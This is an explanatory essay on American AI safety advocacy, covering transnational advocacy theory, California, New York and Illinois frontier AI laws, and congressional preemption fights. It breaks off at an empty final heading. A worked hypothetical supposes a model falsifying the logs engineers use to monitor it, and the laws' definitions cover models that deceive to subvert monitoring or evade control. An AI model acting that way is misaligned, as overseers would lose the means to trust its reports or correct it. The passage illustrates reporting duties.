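# Domestic political channels and international red lines in American AI safety advocacy

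## Why American advocates can press their own government directly

AI safety advocacy is the organised effort to make governments limit the dangers of advanced AI, from its use in building weapons to the loss of human control over it. In the United States, much of it concerns frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models. Most are headquartered there, so the American government is best placed to restrain them. Advocates have pressed it through state legislatures, Congress, elections and the courts, and have cited opinion polls as evidence of what voters want. They have also called for international agreements, partly in the hope that other governments might influence Washington where Americans cannot. Political scientists have studied when campaigners gain by seeking such support abroad since the 1990s, mostly in human rights and environmental campaigns.

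### The boomerang pattern

The best-known explanation of why advocates seek help abroad is the "boomerang" described in Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink's *Activists beyond Borders* (1998). A group that cannot move its own government, because the government represses it or will not listen, takes its information to an organisation abroad. That organisation takes the case to its own government or to an international body, which then presses the first government.

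In Chile, for example, an amnesty law still kept courts from trying officers for killings and disappearances under the dictator Augusto Pinochet after the country returned to democracy in 1990. Chilean activists went to Spain. *Patterns of Dynamic Multilevel Governance and the Insider-Outsider Coalition* (Sikkink, 2005) describes how they worked there with a prosecutors' association and a left-wing party to bring a case before a court that could hear international crimes committed elsewhere. The Spanish case led to Pinochet's arrest in London in 1998. Britain eventually let him go home, but by then Chile's Supreme Court had ruled that a disappearance is an ongoing crime and so falls outside the amnesty. Victims reopened hundreds of cases.

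Chile was a democracy throughout this episode, and its institutions were open on most subjects but closed on one. Sikkink's later work builds on that kind of difference.

### Four combinations of open and closed institutions

Sikkink sorts campaigns by how open a country's own institutions are to campaigners on a given issue and how open the relevant international institutions are. Openness here depends largely on procedure. For example, groups can obtain consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council, and many of the bodies connected to it let them speak at meetings and submit papers. The International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization (WTO) had no such arrangements when Sikkink wrote.

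| Institutions at home | International institutions | What Sikkink expects campaigners to do | Sikkink's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Closed | Achieve little; those who persist try to open one side or the other | Abortion rights campaigns in Latin America |
| Closed | Open | Use the boomerang: find allies abroad who will press the government from above | Chilean victims of the dictatorship |
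| Open | Closed | Defend what they have won at home, by lobbying their own government to block or reform the international body | American campaigns against the North American Free Trade Agreement and the WTO |
| Open | Open | Work mainly at home and keep foreign allies in reserve | Argentine human rights groups after the return to democracy |

The United States belongs in the lower half of the table because it is an open polity, a political system in which outsiders can reach decision-makers through elections, legislatures, courts and a free press. The issue determines which of the two lower rows applies. On trade, American campaigners faced closed international bodies and lobbied Congress to vote against joining them. On the Iraq war, Sikkink tentatively places the American peace movement in the bottom row, remarking that domestic institutions were not formally closed to it but had been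 "rather deaf to its demands".

AI is harder to place because no worldwide body has authority over frontier developers, so there is no international institution to classify as open or closed. Campaigners would be expected to act in much the same way in either row, though. Those who can get a hearing at home will spend most of their effort there because, as Sikkink puts it, domestic change is closer and deals more directly with the problem. Sikkink adds that campaigners act on the openings they perceive, and that a country can move from one row to another. American politics on AI is open for now, but a change in the law could alter that.

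American advocates, like many others, start at home. E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* argues that scholars had come to read the boomerang too narrowly, as a story of campaigners in poor countries calling on organisations in rich ones. It describes activists who choose a level of government, then a target, then whether to work inside institutions or protest outside them, and who may never need a foreign partner. Mayan beekeepers, for instance, joined with local businesses and used the Mexican courts against a multinational company. Hall, Reiners and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for Transnational Advocacy*, count more than twenty permanent digital campaigning organisations, including MoveOn in the United States, that mobilise their members to press national politicians rather than seek access to international bodies.

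### Foreign pressure on a great power

A boomerang works when foreign pressure threatens something the target government wants. In May 1998 President Carlos Menem of Argentina travelled to Scandinavia to seek business, but the Swedish and Finnish governments asked about a Swede and a Finn who had disappeared under the military dictatorship of 1976 to 1983. Menem was due in Paris soon after, where President Jacques Chirac wanted Argentina to extradite a naval officer over the kidnapping of two French nuns. A few hours before the two presidents met, an Argentine judge known for loyalty to Menem ordered the detention of Jorge Rafael Videla, the former junta leader. Sikkink infers from the timing that the judge was responding to Menem's needs on the trip, which seems right. But Argentine lawyers had already built the case, and the foreign governments could apply the final pressure because Menem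 needed their goodwill that week.

An American president is seldom vulnerable to pressure from an outside power. The United States is more often the outside power whose support campaigners in other countries need. In Guatemala, a UN-backed commission and the country's own prosecutors forced President Otto Pérez Molina from office in 2015 over corruption. Two years later they tried to bring down his successor, Jimmy Morales, and failed. Fading American support helped Morales survive.

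Campaigns that looked abroad for help against Washington have a poor record. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American peace movement found international institutions more receptive than its own government. An alliance of movements, governments and international organisations tried to deny the war foreign support, but the invasion went ahead. E-International Relations also describes a campaign against nuclear weapons that began in the United States and Britain. It won a major victory in 1996, when the International Court of Justice issued an advisory opinion that the use or threat of such weapons was generally contrary to international law, though the court left open the case of a state whose survival is at stake. The campaign made little progress in either the United States or Britain, and both countries kept their arsenals.

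Foreign opinion has had more influence when it joined a coalition that Americans had already built. In the 1980s President Ronald Reagan's plan for missile defences in space threatened the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against missiles. Arms control experts, European allies and a congressional bloc in which Senator Sam Nunn was prominent all defended the treaty. It survived the decade, though it is hard to say how much the Europeans contributed.

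### The American routes

An American group that opposes a federal policy can do a lot to challenge it at home. It can lobby members of Congress for a statute and work to elect or defeat them. House members face voters every two years and senators every six. The group can also sue, or ask a state attorney general (the state's chief legal officer) to sue. It can commission polls and show legislators the results, although polls are better at measuring which side people favour than how much weight they give the issue when they vote (its salience).

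State governments matter most when the federal government will not act. A state needs no federal permission to legislate on public safety, consumer protection or the conduct of business. Its laws can apply to companies that do business there even if they are headquartered elsewhere, and its attorney general can often enforce them. In about half the states, including California, voters can also enact laws by ballot measure. A company that offers one product nationwide may find it simpler to follow a large state's rule everywhere than to vary its practices by state, so one state's law can change how companies operate in others.

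This route is vulnerable to preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Under the Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also reserve a whole subject to federal law, even if the federal rules are minimal. In Sikkink's terms, a broad preemption statute would close part of the American system on one subject while leaving it open on others, much as the amnesty law did in Chile.

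Federalism allows a kind of boomerang inside the country. Sikkink's example is the civil rights movement in the South, whose activists were too weak to defeat segregationists locally and chose tactics to try to provoke federal intervention. Advocates who find Congress unresponsive can do the reverse and turn to state governments.

Having several routes also means that a campaign can survive a defeat on one of them, provided the campaigners don't treat that defeat as final. In Uruguay, human rights groups tried to overturn their country's amnesty law in a public vote, lost, and then for years almost gave up looking for a way through the courts. Argentine groups, facing similar laws, felt no obligation to defer to majority opinion and kept bringing cases. They argued, among other things, that the amnesty did not cover the kidnapping of prisoners' children, and the judge detained Videla on that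 charge.

### Access and influence

Open political systems clearly give advocates access, meaning the ability to put their case to the people who decide. *Nonprofit Environmental Organizations in World Politics* (1995) argues that these systems also give advocates influence over the decisions themselves. It holds that campaigners working across borders are more likely to reach their goals in countries where society dominates the state, because those countries have more points of entry. The American evidence gives reason to doubt that access leads to influence so easily.

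In 1986 and 1987 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up seismic stations near both countries' main nuclear test sites to show that outsiders could verify a ban on testing. The partnership quickly gained a hearing in Congress, and in 1986 the House voted for a one-year moratorium on American tests. It never became law. The Reagan administration opposed it, as did Republicans in Congress and some leading Democrats, including Nunn, who had sided with arms controllers over the missile defence treaty. The campaigners could reach members of Congress as easily as before, but they lacked a majority that could make the moratorium law.

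Passing a law is difficult. A federal bill normally has to clear a committee, the full House and the Senate, where opponents can hold up most legislation unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. The president can then veto it, and the veto stands unless two-thirds of both chambers vote to override. Opponents can stop a bill by winning at any one of these stages, which helps advocates when they want to block a bill themselves, such as a federal statute preempting state AI laws. State bills also have to get through committees and floor votes, and governors can veto them.

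The other side can use all of these routes too. Companies lobby, sue and commission polls. They and their investors can also give to a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums to support or attack candidates but may not give money to them or coordinate its spending with them. A safety group's donors can do the same, but they may have much less to give. Opposing groups can also copy each other's campaigning methods. Hall and colleagues describe CitizenGo, a right-wing organisation that copied the techniques of progressive digital groups, grew to 18 million members, and put $32.7 million into anti-gender campaigns in Europe between 2008 and 2018. They also note that celebrities can often reach Congress more easily than many advocacy organisations, but don't necessarily help the cause they speak for.

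### Campaigns that start at the international end

Some campaigns reverse the ordinary boomerang, which goes from local to international and back to local. The political scientist Christopher Pallas, in *Inverting the Boomerang* (2016), describes international organisations that are blocked in an international forum, start their own campaign, and recruit local activists to help them win it. Pallas finds that these inverse boomerangs are presumed to be as legitimate as ordinary ones, but represent the people they speak for less well and are less accountable to them.

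Advocates have used a similar approach through a national legislature to influence an international institution. Both ENDS's *US Congress against weaker safeguards of World Bank* describes how the Dutch environmental organisation joined groups from the United States, Germany and Indonesia to oppose weaker safeguards at the World Bank. They spent months persuading members of Congress to write a letter of objection. The United States is the Bank's largest shareholder, and Both ENDS credits Congress with preventing the change. Both ENDS is assessing its own campaign, but its account is consistent with *Congress Underestimated* (2013), which finds that over forty years Congress made persistent and often successful efforts to shape day-to-day US participation in the Bank.

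American AI safety advocates can already lobby Congress directly, which makes it less obvious what they would gain from an international red line. A red line is a limit on AI uses or behaviours that several governments agree no one may cross, whether or not the agreement is legally binding. One example would be a ban on AI systems that copy themselves to new computers without human permission. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal launched in 2025, asks governments for limits of this kind. Judging how useful they would be to a campaign inside the United States requires knowing what each domestic route has achieved and whether an international rule would have changed the result. Laws in force and changes in how companies or officials behave count as achievements, but a meeting with a senator does not. Any estimate of what an international rule would have changed is partly conjecture,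 though research on when treaties change what states do can inform it.

International rules can change a domestic result in the right conditions. The Grandmothers of the Plaza de Mayo, an Argentine group searching for children whom the dictatorship had taken from its victims, persuaded their foreign ministry to press for a right to identity in the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Argentina's constitution makes international law part of domestic law, so once the country ratified the convention, Sikkink writes, judges had a legal basis for ordering blood tests over the objections of adoptive parents, and convictions became easier to get. In the United States, the Senate must approve a treaty by a two-thirds vote, and courts often won't apply one until Congress passes a law to carry it out. The United States signed the same convention in 1995 but has never ratified it.

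## State frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

State legislatures have given American AI safety advocates their first binding rules on frontier developers. California enacted a law in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. The three laws share most of their wording, and all are milder than a 2024 California bill that never took effect.

### SB 1047 and its veto

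State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in 2024. Three groups led the campaign for it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a research nonprofit; Encode Justice, a youth-led AI policy group; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy. The bill covered models whose training cost over $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations, or individual calculations.

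The bill would have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a mass-casualty weapon or a major cyberattack. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill that followed, lists the earlier bill's other requirements. Before training a model, a developer would have had to adopt safety protocols and be able to shut the whole system down. It would also have had to hire an outside auditor. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to find out whether a customer meant to train a covered model. If a model caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety, the fine could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30 per cent for a repeat offence.

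Wiener weakened the bill in August 2024 to win over critics. According to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*, the new version replaced a planned state agency, the Frontier Model Division, with a smaller board. Developers no longer had to submit safety test results under threat of perjury, and anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning an open model was exempt from a developer's duties. The amendments also changed the standard from "reasonable assurance" of safety to "reasonable care". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* says this change probably made the bill less rigorous but more predictable, because courts have applied the reasonable care standard for hundreds of years.

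The changes led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to cautiously support the bill. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports that the company disliked the state's remaining powers to act before harm occurred and to set binding requirements for auditors. Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, also backed the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

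Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security", and that it did not account for whether a model was used in high-risk settings. But he also accepted that California might need to act without Congress and rejected waiting for a catastrophe. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action promised to keep working on legislation.

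### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley to advise on regulating frontier models. The group's June 2025 report emphasised transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation, and Wiener rewrote a pending bill, SB 53, to follow much of it. Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project sponsored the bill.

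Anthropic, the state labour federation and dozens of civil society groups supported SB 53. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce and the industry associations TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association said they would oppose the bill unless Wiener amended it.

An earlier version had passed the state Senate 37–0, but opponents still won large concessions in the Assembly. The committee's analysis lists them:

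- The bill lost its requirement for independent audits, which would have begun in 2030.
- The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- The revenue at which the main duties begin rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- The attorney general lost the power to adjust which developers the law covers. A state department may now only recommend changes to the legislature.
- Contractors lost whistleblower protection, so outside testers and auditors do not have it.
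- Risk assessments of models that a company uses internally became confidential.
- Several kinds of incident became reportable only if they actually cause harm.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after vetoing its predecessor, SB 1047. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* called it the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. SB 53 also covers fewer companies than SB 1047 would have, although Newsom had complained that the earlier bill was too narrow. Industry associations made the same complaint about SB 53, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that small developers can build powerful models. Newsom signed it anyway, which suggests that he cared more about what the bill required of companies than about how many it covered.

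### New York's RAISE Act

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, who later ran for Congress, sponsored New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version that passed both chambers in June 2025 was stricter than SB 53. It barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a restriction similar to one in SB 1047. It also set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

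Governor Kathy Hochul proposed cuts to New York's RAISE Act after lobbying by the technology industry, according to *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*, aggregoctt's repost of press coverage. She signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it in the next session, a common procedure in New York. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the act while asking for a federal law.

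The amendment replaced much of New York's RAISE Act with California's text. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced a test based on computing with California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The amendment also removed the ban on deploying unreasonably risky models. An early version of the act protected whistleblowers, but the final law has no such section.

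New York kept some provisions that California lacks. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law at the developers' expense, and it can write rules, including additional reporting requirements. That power may matter more than anything else in the act, because the office can tighten the law without new legislation.

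### Illinois's SB 315

Two Democrats, Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech, led the Illinois bill in their chambers. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the bill had been in the Senate since early 2025 when Edly-Allen filed the first of four amendments on 11 May 2026. The Senate passed it 52–5 on 21 May, and the House passed it 110–0 on 27 May. The Republican leaders of both chambers co-sponsored it. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

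Legislators had other Illinois bills as alternatives to SB 315. Didech's earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, combined audits of frontier developers with child protection duties for chatbot companies. SB 315 kept the audits but left out the chatbot duties. Another bill would have protected developers from liability for critical harms they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, if they published a safety protocol. SB 315 gives no such protection and leaves existing legal remedies intact.

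Illinois therefore enacted the audit that California had dropped ten months earlier, with a start date two years sooner than California had planned.

### The enacted laws compared

The figures below come from the texts of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

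| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028 |
| Frontier model | Over 10²⁶ operations in training, including later fine-tuning | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Trains frontier models and had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including affiliates | Same | Same |
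| Catastrophic risk | Foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident of a listed kind | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | Large developers | Large developers, "in detail" | Large developers, from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having facts to reasonably believe, that one occurred | 72 hours after having facts to reasonably believe that one occurred |
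| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees who handle safety risks | None in the act | Employees who handle safety risks |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Statement filed with the state in order to operate | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
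| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; the new office for filing failures | Attorney general; the state emergency agency for filing failures |

All three laws list the same three kinds of incident in their definition of catastrophic risk: a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or it evades the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes lawful federal government activity, so the laws do not cover most military uses.

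A large developer's central duty is to publish and comply with a safety framework, a document describing how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, secures its models against theft and responds to incidents. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them. Roughly every three months, it must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from models it uses internally. These summaries cover models the public may never see, and companies may run their most capable models internally for months before release.

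The theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury, and the same condition applies to loss of control. But a developer must report a model that deceives it to subvert monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, when the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

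The Illinois audit checks whether a company has done what the law and its own framework require. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the company, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The company must give the auditor the unredacted documents, though it can require the auditor to read them on its premises. The auditor reports on whether the company substantially complied, where it fell short and how good its internal controls are. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The law sets no minimum level of safety for the framework, so an auditor could find that a company fully complied with a weak one.

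### An incident under the three laws

Suppose a company offers a model in all three states. It trained the model with 2×10²⁶ operations, above the 10²⁶ threshold, and had $600 million in revenue last year, above the $500 million threshold, so it is a large frontier developer under all three states' laws. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, its engineers establish that the model has been falsifying the logs they use to monitor it. No one has been hurt, but the engineers conclude that the falsification, which was not part of a test, materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

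By 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March, the company must report to New York's new office and to two Illinois authorities, the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. It must report to California's Office of Emergency Services by 16 March. Each report gives the date of the incident, why it qualifies and a short description, so one document could serve for all three states.

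If the engineers find that the model also poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has until 9 a.m. on Tuesday 2 March to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. It would still have to file the ordinary reports afterwards.

The company must also carry out whatever response it promised in its framework. California and New York could fine it for failing to do so, but Illinois could not until its framework requirement starts in 2028. None of the laws would require the company to withdraw the model, pause its training or tell the public. The reports are exempt from public records requests in all three states.

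If the company reported nothing to anyone, it would face up to $1 million in penalties in each state for a first violation. The maximum total of $3 million is 0.5% of its annual revenue. If it had broken each law before, the maximum total would be $7 million.

If its revenue were $400 million, the company would still have to file the same incident reports, because that duty applies to every frontier developer. But the penalty sections in all three laws apply only to large frontier developers, so the attorneys general could not use them to fine the company for failing to report.

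### How the laws spread

These state laws have national reach for several reasons. California's law places duties on the companies themselves, many of which are in the state. The groups behind SB 1047 counted 32 of the Forbes top 50 AI companies there. The main obligation is to publish documents on a website, which anyone can read. It is also easier for a developer that runs the same model for all its customers to follow one state's rule everywhere.

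New York's law applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state. A developer could avoid the law only by keeping its models away from New Yorkers, which would cost far more than complying. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine wrote for companies that must comply, concludes that the three states have established a "de facto national compliance standard". That could change if Congress overrides the state laws or a court strikes them down.

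Each state built on the text of the one before. California's law, which drew on the European Union's AI Act, opens with a finding that major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily but that not all of them report enough. New York's amendment repeats this finding almost word for word. In Illinois, a bill before SB 315 copied another of California's findings, that smaller companies' models may one day need legislation too. SB 315 then combined California's whistleblower section with New York's 72-hour deadline, filing requirement and penalties, and added the audit.

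Copying earlier laws made later ones easier to pass, since legislators could point to a text that companies were already following. It also gave campaigners another chance to pass provisions they had lost. The audit requirement was in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, and was dropped from SB 53 in the bill's final weeks. It became law only in Illinois. The ban on releasing dangerous models failed in California and New York, and Illinois did not include it.

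### The cost of differing rules

Companies argue that separate state laws make them pay repeatedly to comply with much the same requirements. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork" of state rules. Even Anthropic, in its letter supporting SB 53, wrote that it would prefer federal rules, but that AI would keep advancing while Washington tried to agree on them. The industry associations that sought to amend SB 53 also objected to particular provisions. They thought a $1 million penalty was too high for what might be a paperwork error, wanted 60 days to correct mistakes and doubted that the state could protect quarterly risk summaries from hackers.

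The complaint about differences between states is weak so far. The laws define a frontier model, a large developer and a catastrophic risk in the same way. A company that reports within 72 hours and undergoes the Illinois audit will meet most of the requirements in the other two states, though it must still send documents to several offices. California and New York also allow their agencies to accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident reporting rule. Illinois will do so only if the federal rule requires audits at least as strict as its own. The heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, for which a few more filings are a minor expense. The complaint would be stronger if twenty states passed laws with different definitions, or if New York's office used its power to write rules that conflict with California's.

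Some critics add that the state laws will reveal little about which policies work, although a traditional argument for state regulation is that states can try different policies and learn from the results. The same few companies must comply with all three laws, and they usually adopt one set of practices for the whole country. If safety improves after 2028, it will be hard to tell whether the Illinois audits were responsible, because there will be no comparable companies that weren't audited. Making the laws alike keeps compliance costs down but also removes most of the differences that states could learn from. Still, the audits should produce information that nobody outside the companies has now, including how often developers depart from their own frameworks.

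The laws also require little testing of the models. Developers must describe how they assess catastrophic risk, but no state tells them which tests to run or what result is good enough. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten governance principles and found it "foundational but limited". One defense of this approach is that legislators do not yet know which tests to require. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* similarly presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later regulation. That is a good reason to begin with disclosure, but the approach depends on legislators returning to the subject once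 they have that evidence.

### Enforcement so far

It is too early to judge how well the states will enforce these laws. California's SB 53 has applied for less than a year, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53.

Outsiders will find compliance hard to check. CalMatters (2025) points out that incident reports go to legislators and the governor instead of the public, and that the state may redact what companies call trade secrets even from those reports. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish its first summary of incidents, with the companies' names removed, on 1 January 2027. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

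The laws have probably had only a modest effect on companies' behaviour so far. Anthropic told legislators that SB 53 would formalise what it and many other frontier companies already did. It argued that the benefit would be to stop developers from cutting their safety and disclosure programmes if competition tempted them to. This is plausible and would be a real achievement, but it is difficult to observe, because a company that keeps publishing its risk assessments in 2027 might have done so anyway.

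### What the laws prohibit

These laws require disclosure and, in Illinois, audits, but they prohibit very little. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and in California and Illinois they may not silence or punish employees who report dangers. New York and Illinois also bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the state cannot reject it on the grounds that a model is dangerous, so the requirement is not a safety licence. The penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees.

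No state makes it illegal to build or release a model with a particular dangerous capability. The definition of catastrophic risk determines what companies must assess and report, although it resembles a list of red lines in covering help with weapons of mass destruction, autonomous crime and escape from human control. A developer that honestly discloses such a risk may still release the model.

The closest thing to a red line is a company's duty to comply with its own framework. If the framework commits the company to withhold any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until certain safeguards are in place, releasing such a model without them breaks the law, and the attorney general can seek a penalty. But the company writes the framework and can change it. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and its reasons, so it could relax a commitment,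 release a model under the new terms and explain the change afterwards. Publicity is the main deterrent, and a fine of $1 million adds little for a company with billions in revenue.

An international red line could become enforceable under these laws only through a developer's framework, which must describe how the developer approaches incorporating "international standards". A company could satisfy that requirement by explaining why it had not adopted a particular standard. But if it wrote an internationally agreed limit into its framework, the attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois could penalise it for crossing that limit, even if the Senate had not ratified a treaty.

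## Preemption and federal safety bills in Congress

Congress can override state laws on frontier AI, so AI safety advocates have fought two campaigns in Washington since 2025. They and their allies have so far kept Congress from overriding state AI laws. The advocates have also sought a federal safety law but had not won one as of December 2026.

### The 2025 moratorium

In spring 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state and local AI regulation into the One Big Beautiful Bill, President Donald Trump's main tax and spending bill. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, led the effort in the Senate, arguing that state rules would hold back the market.

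The ban was a moratorium, which pauses states' authority for a time and need not put federal rules in its place (Center for American Progress, 2025). States would have lost the power to regulate AI until the mid-2030s, without any requirement that Congress regulate it instead.

Republicans moved the bill under budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass tax and spending measures by a simple majority, so Cruz needed no Democratic votes. Because reconciliation bills may contain only provisions that affect the budget, he had to recast the ban as a condition on federal broadband money.

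On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had negotiated a shorter version with Cruz and then abandoned it. There was less opposition than the vote suggests, because Cruz and other supporters also voted for removal once they saw they would lose. Still, the majority party failed to pass a provision that needed only its own votes.

### The second attempt and the executive order

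Republican leaders tried again within five months. In November 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said they were looking to add a ban on enforcing state AI laws to the defense authorization bill, which Congress passes every year and often carries unrelated measures. Trump urged them to include it in that bill or pass it separately. Quinlan (2025) reports in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called the proposal "a poison pill".

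Scalise gave up in early December, conceding that the defense bill was not the "best place" for preemption. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* attributes both defeats to Cruz and Scalise asking Congress to remove state rules without offering a meaningful federal standard. That explanation fits the next serious proposal, which included a long list of federal duties.

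Trump then acted without Congress, issuing Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. The order called for a "minimally burdensome national standard", directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened some states' broadband funding. But a president cannot cancel a state law by order. The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, therefore concluded that preemption would still need a bipartisan compromise in Congress, in a commentary on the latest attempt at one (WLF, 2026).

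The order did not stop states from advancing AI bills. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act the same month, and five months later the Illinois House passed its own bill with no votes against.

### Why the blocking coalition held

The opponents of preemption had little in common. According to Quinlan, more than 260 state legislators called the moratorium "reckless". State attorneys general and privacy groups also objected, and seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress to drop it. By November, child-safety, consumer, civil rights and states' rights groups had also come out against preemption.

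These groups opposed preemption for different reasons. Governors and state legislators wanted to protect their power to make law, and attorneys general their power to enforce it. Child-safety groups worried about losing state rules on chatbots and sexual deepfakes. Many conservatives distrust both federal power and large technology companies. AI safety groups wanted to keep state laws on frontier AI. Whittaker's *Tech Policy 2026 Look Ahead*, written for the centrist think tank Third Way, called preemption the Republican Party's biggest internal divide on technology, because many Republicans in Congress did not want to override laws their own states were passing.

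These groups could stay united because they only had to agree to oppose preemption. A group concerned about deepfakes and a group concerned about biological weapons can both oppose a ban on state laws, but they would write very different federal statutes. Senate procedure also helped them. The Center for American Progress notes that a preemption measure needs 60 votes outside reconciliation. Republicans held 53 seats, so they needed at least seven Democrats.

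A federal safety bill faces the same 60-vote threshold in the Senate, so the advantage advocates have in blocking preemption does not help them pass one. Opponents of preemption also have to defeat it every time someone slips it into a large bill, because it only has to pass once.

### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two other Republicans and two other Democrats joined them. Unlike earlier attempts at preemption, the draft offered a federal standard in exchange. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes the sponsors' argument that policy for such a transformative technology will last only if both parties write it.

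The draft bill would have preempted, for three years, any state or local law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still have regulated the use of AI, and their general laws would still have applied to AI companies. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office listed the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois among those the bill would "federalize", along with a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The bill did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

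AI safety groups criticized the draft the same day. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said it would turn the existing minimum of state protection into a federal maximum. ARI had already begun an advertising campaign in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but thought it gave too little protection to justify overriding the states. On the right, Representative Chip Roy of Texas called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

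The objection was to accepting preemption in exchange for federal rules, rather than to the rules themselves. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but worse than nothing as written because its preemption was so broad.

### The AI Risk Evaluation Act

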